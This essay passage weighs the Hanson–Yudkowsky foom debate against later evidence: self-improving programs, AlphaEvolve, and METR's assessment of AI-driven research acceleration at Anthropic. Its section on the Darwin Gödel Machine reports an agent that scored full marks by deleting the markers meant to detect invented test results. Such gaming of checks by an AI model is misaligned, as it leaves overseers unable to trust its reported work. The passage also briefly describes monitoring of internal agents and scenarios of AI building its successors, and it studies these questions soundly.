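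Evans and colleagues also discuss reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the text these models produce along the way, different points of view question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this internal debate, the models reasoned more accurately. They take this as evidence that good reasoning is social even within a single mind. But if a society can exist within one model, the distinction between a society and a single mind no longer counts against foom, since one company could own the whole society. Yudkowsky had told Chollet that it makes little difference whether an AI is one agent or a hundred, provided that from outside it behaves as if it had consistent goals.

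Crivello had also pointed out that nobody can duplicate a brilliant scientist, but anyone with enough chips could run a million copies of a brilliant AI. *Morning Coffee*, a personal blog, agrees with Chollet that most human intelligence lies in civilization, and takes this as a guide to building a more powerful AI, since one language model can already run as thousands or millions of agents. A million copies would not automatically form a civilization, because they would begin with the same knowledge and the same blind spots. Franklin's 129 men would not have learned to build a snow house any sooner if there had been ten copies of each. AI copies would have to specialize and learn different things, as people do, though they might be able to share what they learned much faster than people can.

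Improvement by a society need not be slow or spread among many owners. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a loop of recursive improvement that runs through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any AI rewriting itself. The paper adds that a growing role for AI does not by itself show that such a loop is running, and it regards a loop that runs with little human direction as uncertain.

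*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that no AI system has ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people. Even where a program searches for better versions of itself, people decide what it may change and what counts as better. That is how the loops have worked so far, but it may be only because nobody has yet managed without people. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that leading AI developers believed machines were beginning to speed up their own development. These developers have an interest in saying so, and their claim doesn't contradict Chollet, who had always expected civilization to use AI to improve AI.

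### The premise the critics need

The history of civilization shows that one kind of recursive improvement works, but it cannot by itself show that no other kind does. To rule out foom, the critics also need to explain why a single AI, or a group of AIs controlled by one organization, could not do what a society does.

Chollet's reason was that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed one greater than itself. But almost none of those people tried, and none had a computer until the 1940s. Crivello answered that, at one time, nobody had run 100 metres in under ten seconds either.

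*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) tries to prove something close to what Chollet needs. It measures the intelligence of ideal reasoners with unlimited time by how far up a certain infinite series of numbers their knowledge reaches. If a designer knows exactly how its creation works, and knows that the creation is never wrong, it can work out everything the creation knows and then go one step further, so the designer is always more intelligent. The proof doesn't cover designers who collaborate, since none of them has to know the whole design. This result would support the critics, but the measure ignores speed. Given enough time, the engineers who built AlphaGo Zero could in principle have worked out each of its moves by hand, but they would still have lost to it.

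Diminishing returns are a more promising reason. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues, as Goetz had, that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the pace of Moore's Law took more than eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a million-fold. Researchers running on the chips they designed, as in Yudkowsky's example, would have outpaced the growing difficulty even if their speed had risen only a thousandth as much as the transistor count.

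Chollet's idea of bottlenecks is the best candidate, because some research has to wait for physical processes, such as a crystal growing or a patient recovering. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes his summary, "exponential progress, meet exponential friction", and replies that future systems will not face the same natural limits. Neither the slogan nor the reply includes an estimate of how large the limits are.

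Yudkowsky did guess that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with no improvement in their computers, progress might be fifty times faster. In a simple model where research time is either thinking or waiting, this means that waiting takes up about 2% of the time. If it took up 20%, progress would be just under five times faster. The share presumably differs between writing software and testing drugs, and an AI might find ways to reduce it. Chollet's argument depends on the share being large and Yudkowsky's on it being small, but neither measured it.

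## What has AI since 2008 shown about the two positions?

In 2008 no program could hold a sensible conversation or write much useful code, so Hanson and Yudkowsky argued from the history of brains, farming and chip manufacturing. Programs can now do both, and AI companies use them to help build their successors. The way these programs learned is evidence about the roles of content and architecture in intelligence, and their effect on developers' work is evidence about how strong an improvement loop can be.

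### Learning from what people wrote

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, a standard procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of words, the model can answer questions, translate and write programs. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A programmer can write the core of a transformer in a few hundred lines of code.

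Both men can claim support from language models. Hanson thought a machine would have to inherit what people know, and language models acquire a good part of it from text. Yudkowsky thought a good general method of learning might be fairly short. The method for training transformers is short, and models trained with it learn French, chemistry and tax law without anyone writing rules for them.

Each man had also doubted part of the method that later succeeded. Hanson admired Cyc, but the successful models did not use its hand-typed facts. Yudkowsky doubted that a program could learn much about the world from English sentences. He was thinking of sentences that people had stored as facts, whereas a model trained to predict the next word must learn how the facts fit together. Still, he did not predict that a program could learn so much from text alone.

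It is less clear how much the human writing matters compared with the learning method. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, which Yudkowsky took as a victory. But DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players cannot see everything their opponents do, began by imitating human players. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on large amounts of text and gave it mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it mainly for correct answers and showing it no worked solutions. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. Practice made the model much better at using what it had learned from the text, but without that text it could not have understood the questions.

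### Scoring the predictions

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor searched the debate book for predictions that later events had tested, and asked whose followers would have been more surprised by the fifteen years since the debate. Readers of the resulting post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, disputed several of its judgments.

| Question in 2008 | Reviewer's verdict | An objection from the replies |
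|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky was right that it was not | Hand-written knowledge is slow but still the only real route |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky was right, though both men were very unsure | Neither is close, so nobody has won |
| Would AIs find it easy to share what they know? | Hanson was right that they would | Developers train most new language models from scratch |
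| Would one project's improvements help its rivals? | Hanson was right that they would | What one model has learned doesn't help another |
| Would algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Hanson was right to doubt it | Nobody could use the power until better algorithms came |
| Would AI need a lot of human content? | Too close to call | Clearly yes, so Hanson was right |

The reviewer thought Hanson came out slightly ahead, mainly because of computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps of 1996. The current boom is usually dated to 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin. Its methods were mostly old, but its makers ran them on graphics chips and so could train a much larger network. For the next eight years, the computing power developers used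 for the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

One reply estimated the contributions of algorithms and computing power. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about 44-fold, while the computing used in a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Algorithms thus supplied between five and six doublings, a little under a third of the total, and computing power supplied over thirteen. Another reader objected that the 44-fold figure came from one kind of image network and overstated the general gain. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be very wrong to support what Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

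His defenders had a better argument about what held researchers up. One compared sending today's chips back to 2008 with sending back the 2017 transformer paper and a few others without the chips. This defender thought the papers would have sped up progress more, because researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try and making it work. We can't run that experiment, but if the defender is right, an AI able to do research might remove that bottleneck.

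Hanson had also expected progress to come from many small insights, and Yudkowsky from about ten large ones. The reviewer sided with Hanson and cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said GPT-4 improved on its predecessor in a hundred little ways. A reader answered that the main idea of the transformer was simple and that most of the rest was scale. Both accounts seem fair, and neither describes a breakthrough that one small team could have kept to itself.

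### Can AIs share what they learn?

The evidence on whether AI projects can share improvements matters most directly to foom, because it bears on whether one project could get far ahead of the others. In 2008 Yudkowsky concluded that an improvement to one AI system would do little for another, because no two systems of the day worked alike. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as car designs had, and they did. A better way of training transformers now helps with speech, pictures and text, and anyone who reads about it can use it.

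Passing on what a particular model has learned is harder. Developers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, but generally only if both began as copies of the same partly trained network. They can also connect a network trained on pictures to one trained on text using modest resources. One reader thought that by an AI's "source code" Yudkowsky had meant something closer to its weights than to its general design. On that reading, the reader thought, Yudkowsky was right, because one network's adjustments are useless to a network with different weights.

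The distinction between content and architecture is again hard to apply, because a model's weights hold both its facts and its ways of working things out. If the weights count as content, Hanson has to explain why so little content passes directly between models. If they count as architecture, developers change the architecture every time they train a model, and Yudkowsky has to explain why that takes so many chips.

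Developers have, however, found a way around the problem by training one model on another's words, much as a student learns from a teacher. In 2023 hobbyists improved small, freely available models by training them on answers written by GPT-4, without access to its weights. Companies can also copy a finished model exactly, whereas a teacher cannot copy everything they know into a student.

In a shorter list of verdicts, one reader judged that Yudkowsky won on how general AI systems would be and how soon they would come, and that Hanson won on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. The second verdict matters more for foom. The leading developers in 2026 are large companies with customers, suppliers and close rivals, which is very different from the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario.

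These predictions were incidental to Yudkowsky's main claim, which was about what an AI would do once it could improve itself. An AI can reach that point by a route he didn't foresee.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2021 Richard Ngo made this objection to Yudkowsky directly. He said that Yudkowsky had seen recursive self-improvement as a powerful idea but had paid too little attention to how messy it would be in practice, and so had expected AI to go suddenly from very little self-improvement to a great deal. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had since made AI far more capable with hardly any self-improvement.

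Yudkowsky agreed about deep learning, but answered that he had never claimed an AI would have to improve itself to reach human-level ability. This is mostly consistent with what he wrote in 2008, where he imagined programmers working for years to bring an AI to the critical point. But his institute had said in 2006 that it was raising money to build a self-improving AI, and the idea of a small program that does most of its own growing fits poorly with how language models came about. Ngo was not satisfied, because he thought a theory as deep as Yudkowsky believed his to be should already have made a surprising prediction that came true.

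The same month, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson". He concluded, as Hanson would not have, that reality could again be more extreme than his forecast, and that an AI might start to improve itself at a lower level of ability than the one at which he was confident it would. That is possible, but his forecast failed because he had misjudged where ability comes from. That mistake is a reason to be less sure about the later stages, which could be either more or less extreme than he expected.

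He also separated two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a network's abilities may rise quickly when its developers just give it more computing power or training. The second is that an AI above some threshold can take over its own improvement and reach superintelligence. He was sure only of the second. He thought John von Neumann could very likely do it if he could read his own source code, think very fast and test changes on copies of himself.

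Yudkowsky's 2008 example of an AI that gives itself a better memory assumed a program made of parts it could understand. Language models can't read themselves in that way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that companies grow AIs instead of designing them, and that nobody understands what all the weights do. A model that inspected its own weights would see the same billions of numbers its makers see. It could more easily improve on itself by changing the training recipe and training a successor, as its developers do.

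Hanson has changed his mind less. In March 2023 he again listed what a foom would require. Someone would have to ask an AI to improve itself, and the AI would have to find a method far better than everyone else's. The method would have to work for a very wide range of tasks and keep working through many rounds, and its owners would have to fail to notice. He thought each of these unlikely, given how innovation usually goes.

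### What do self-improving programs change?

Researchers have built many programs that improve AI systems, most of which change things near the content end. Voyager, a 2023 program that plays Minecraft, saves each skill it learns as code to reuse later. Promptbreeder, from the same year, rewrites the instructions given to a language model, and also the instructions it uses to do that rewriting. Both programs get more out of a model without changing the model itself, much as a person can get more done by keeping better notes.

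The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, begins with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The agent reads records of its failures on a set of programming problems, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system tests the changed agent and adds it to a growing archive if it still works. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive to modify next. It favours agents that have scored well but sometimes chooses weaker ones, because changes to a weak agent may eventually produce a good one.

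After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a test that uses real software faults, and from 14% to about 31% on a second test. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, a record of past attempts, and a step that produces several solutions and chooses between them. When the researchers had the original agent propose every change, the gains tapered off sooner, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. The best agent's code also helped other language models. With a newer model, it scored nearly 60%, compared with 19% for the starting version.

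These results support Hanson more than the machine's name suggests. The language model never changed, so it corresponds to the human brain in Yudkowsky's account of the history of science. All the improvements were in tools and working habits, and they carried over to other models. After a run that took about two weeks and cost some $22,000, the best agent was only about as good as the best freely available one that people had designed. Another weakness appeared when the researchers asked for a version that would stop inventing the results of tests it had not run. One agent got full marks by deleting the markers they used to detect invented results.

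AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on things nearer the other end. Its users supply a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes, and the system scores each new version and includes the best ones in its next request to the models. It found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, where the method used since 1969 needed 49. It also found a better rule for assigning work to Google's computers, which freed about 0.7% of their capacity, and simplified a circuit in an upcoming generation of Google's AI chips.

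AlphaEvolve found a way to run an important step in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had slightly sped up the training of its own successor. If every round saved a further 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said each round took months. This feedback loop does run through something like architecture, but in 2025 it was very weak.

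Few programs have changed the rules by which AI systems learn. In 2025 another DeepMind team had a program search for a better way for game-playing agents to learn from rewards. On a standard set of Atari games, the method it found beat the ones people had designed. The researchers wrote the search procedure, and the program did not apply the new method to itself.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

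These experiments are small compared with the use of AI inside the companies, where staff work with language models all day. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic divided the work of making a new model into engineering, such as writing code and running the machines, and research. It also reported results from a test of whether AI systems could rerun published studies and confirm their findings. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later.

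In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported an attempt to measure how much of the company's own research AI was doing. Its index rates tasks from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works entirely alone. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's summary in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and over 90% was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5.

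Anthropic produced these figures about itself, and an agent built on Claude sorted the tasks, 15,000 of them according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself warned about using AI to judge AI's work. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people do the slow ones, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

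Anthropic had earlier relied on surveys of its staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reviewed one in May and thought it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also complained that Anthropic had looked for complete automation of research and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before that.

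From August to October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with about fifteen members of staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that the speedup did not come from the company increasing its training computers faster than before.

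According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied four-fifths of the increase, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times. In September, Anthropic had judged in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings are closer than the headlines suggested, since 1.8 is not quite a doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the same card. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably already crossed the line that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

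Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's engineers would need only about one extra month in eighteen if they used ten-year-old computers. If METR is right, Anthropic would need about eighteen months without AI to make the progress it makes in ten with it. That loop would be far stronger than the one that ran through AlphaEvolve a year earlier and, if Yudkowsky guessed right about Intel, far stronger than the one Tim Tyler saw in the chip industry.

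The estimate has several weaknesses. The tests in the index favour tasks that are easy to check, which may make progress look faster than it is, and the period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR also thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The most serious weakness is that outsiders can't check the work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

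### Where the loop might slow down

Staff at Anthropic reported much larger gains than the company as a whole achieved. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reported that users of Anthropic's best internal model said in polls and interviews that it made them, on average, about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because individual output is different from the company's progress.

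But suppose the staff were right about the part of the work AI helps with. In a simple model where AI makes some of the work twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall pace doubles if AI speeds up about 55% of the work. A 100-day project would then take 50 days, about 45 of them spent on the work AI doesn't speed up. Even if the other work took no time at all, the project would still take about 45 days, which is 2.2 times the original pace. To go further, AI would have to take over the untouched part as well.

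Anthropic has already met a bottleneck of the kind Chollet described. According to The Decoder's account of the June essay, human code review had become the new limit at the company. AI may take over the reviewing too, but people would then know less about what they were putting into the next model. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the coming twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the limits had changed several times during the visit.

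Mowshowitz thinks the figures point towards full recursive self-improvement within about a year if present trends continue. Another commentator, Benjamin Todd, extrapolated Anthropic's own index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. But the index covers only about seven months, and the share's rise from 1% to 26% in that time could be extrapolated in many ways. AI probably also took over the easiest tasks first. However, forecasters who expected little have done worse so far. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

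A single rise in speed would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because it might be a one-time gain. The faster pace also has to produce models that raise the pace again. The published estimates have gone from 1.5 in September to 1.7 in the system card for the model Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in November. But METR explained that its figure was higher than the one before because it had included newer, unreleased models, so part of the rise comes from adding data and may not reflect a change in the company's speed between those dates.

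### Who gets the improvements?

Anthropic's reason for removing the evidence bears on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky about sharing. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". A roadmap would be useless to rivals whose systems worked on different principles, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008. So Hanson was right that improvements would transfer. But they will not spread if nobody outside the company knows about them, so they would stay local, as Yudkowsky expected, though for a different reason.

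This kind of secrecy is a weaker barrier than incompatible designs, because staff change jobs, rivals make the same discoveries independently, and companies eventually have to release products. METR studied only Anthropic, so its study doesn't show whether competitors have sped up as much. OpenAI has said it is making good progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. If the others have also doubled their pace, the whole industry is speeding up, which is closer to what Hanson predicted. If they have not, Anthropic would gain about a year of progress on them every year, measured at the old pace, which would be a large advantage but far too slow to count as a foom.

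Hanson's condition that the owners fail to notice does not seem to have been met at Anthropic, which noticed the acceleration, measured it and invited METR in. The public knew less. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's view that the risk report the company published in August had understated the acceleration, and nobody outside could use the models behind the November figures.

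### An institution whose members are replaced

The loop inside Anthropic looks a lot like an institution. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. One monitoring program checks every action before it happens and another reviews the records afterwards. Together they pass about fifty of the most serious cases a week to people. People decide what to work on, and the agents divide up the tasks, leave records for one another and build on earlier results, as scientists do. Someone who thinks civilization is what improves itself could treat this arrangement as a new part of civilization.

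It also resembles what Kremer described, because thousands of extra researchers should produce more ideas even if none is cleverer than the last. But an institution made of people has to work with the brains its members are born with. Anthropic replaces the model its agents run on whenever it finishes a better one, and the agents have helped to build the replacement. That step was missing from the history of farming, writing and science, though Ian C.'s example of people who alter the genes of the next generation includes a very slow version of it.

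Claude does not change its own weights as it works, and training produces a different model from those that helped make it, so this isn't quite a mind rewriting itself either. Anthropic and the newspapers that reported on METR's visit reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and builds its successor with no human help. By that definition, it had not begun by November 2026, though by the looser definition Hanson wanted, it began long before computers. METR's complaint in May suggests why the strict definition can mislead, since most of the acceleration could come while people are still taking part.

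Anthropic described three ways AI development could go. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because energy or chips run short. The company thought this unlikely because it had seen no slowdown, though progress that will later level off looks much the same beforehand. In the second, people still control the direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic said it was on this path. In the third, AI systems build their successors without people.

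Phil Goetz said to watch whether each round of improvement took less time than the last. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so its rounds may now last only a month or two. But companies train several models at once, and nothing public shows how much each of the three helped to make the next, or whether the gaps between them are getting shorter.
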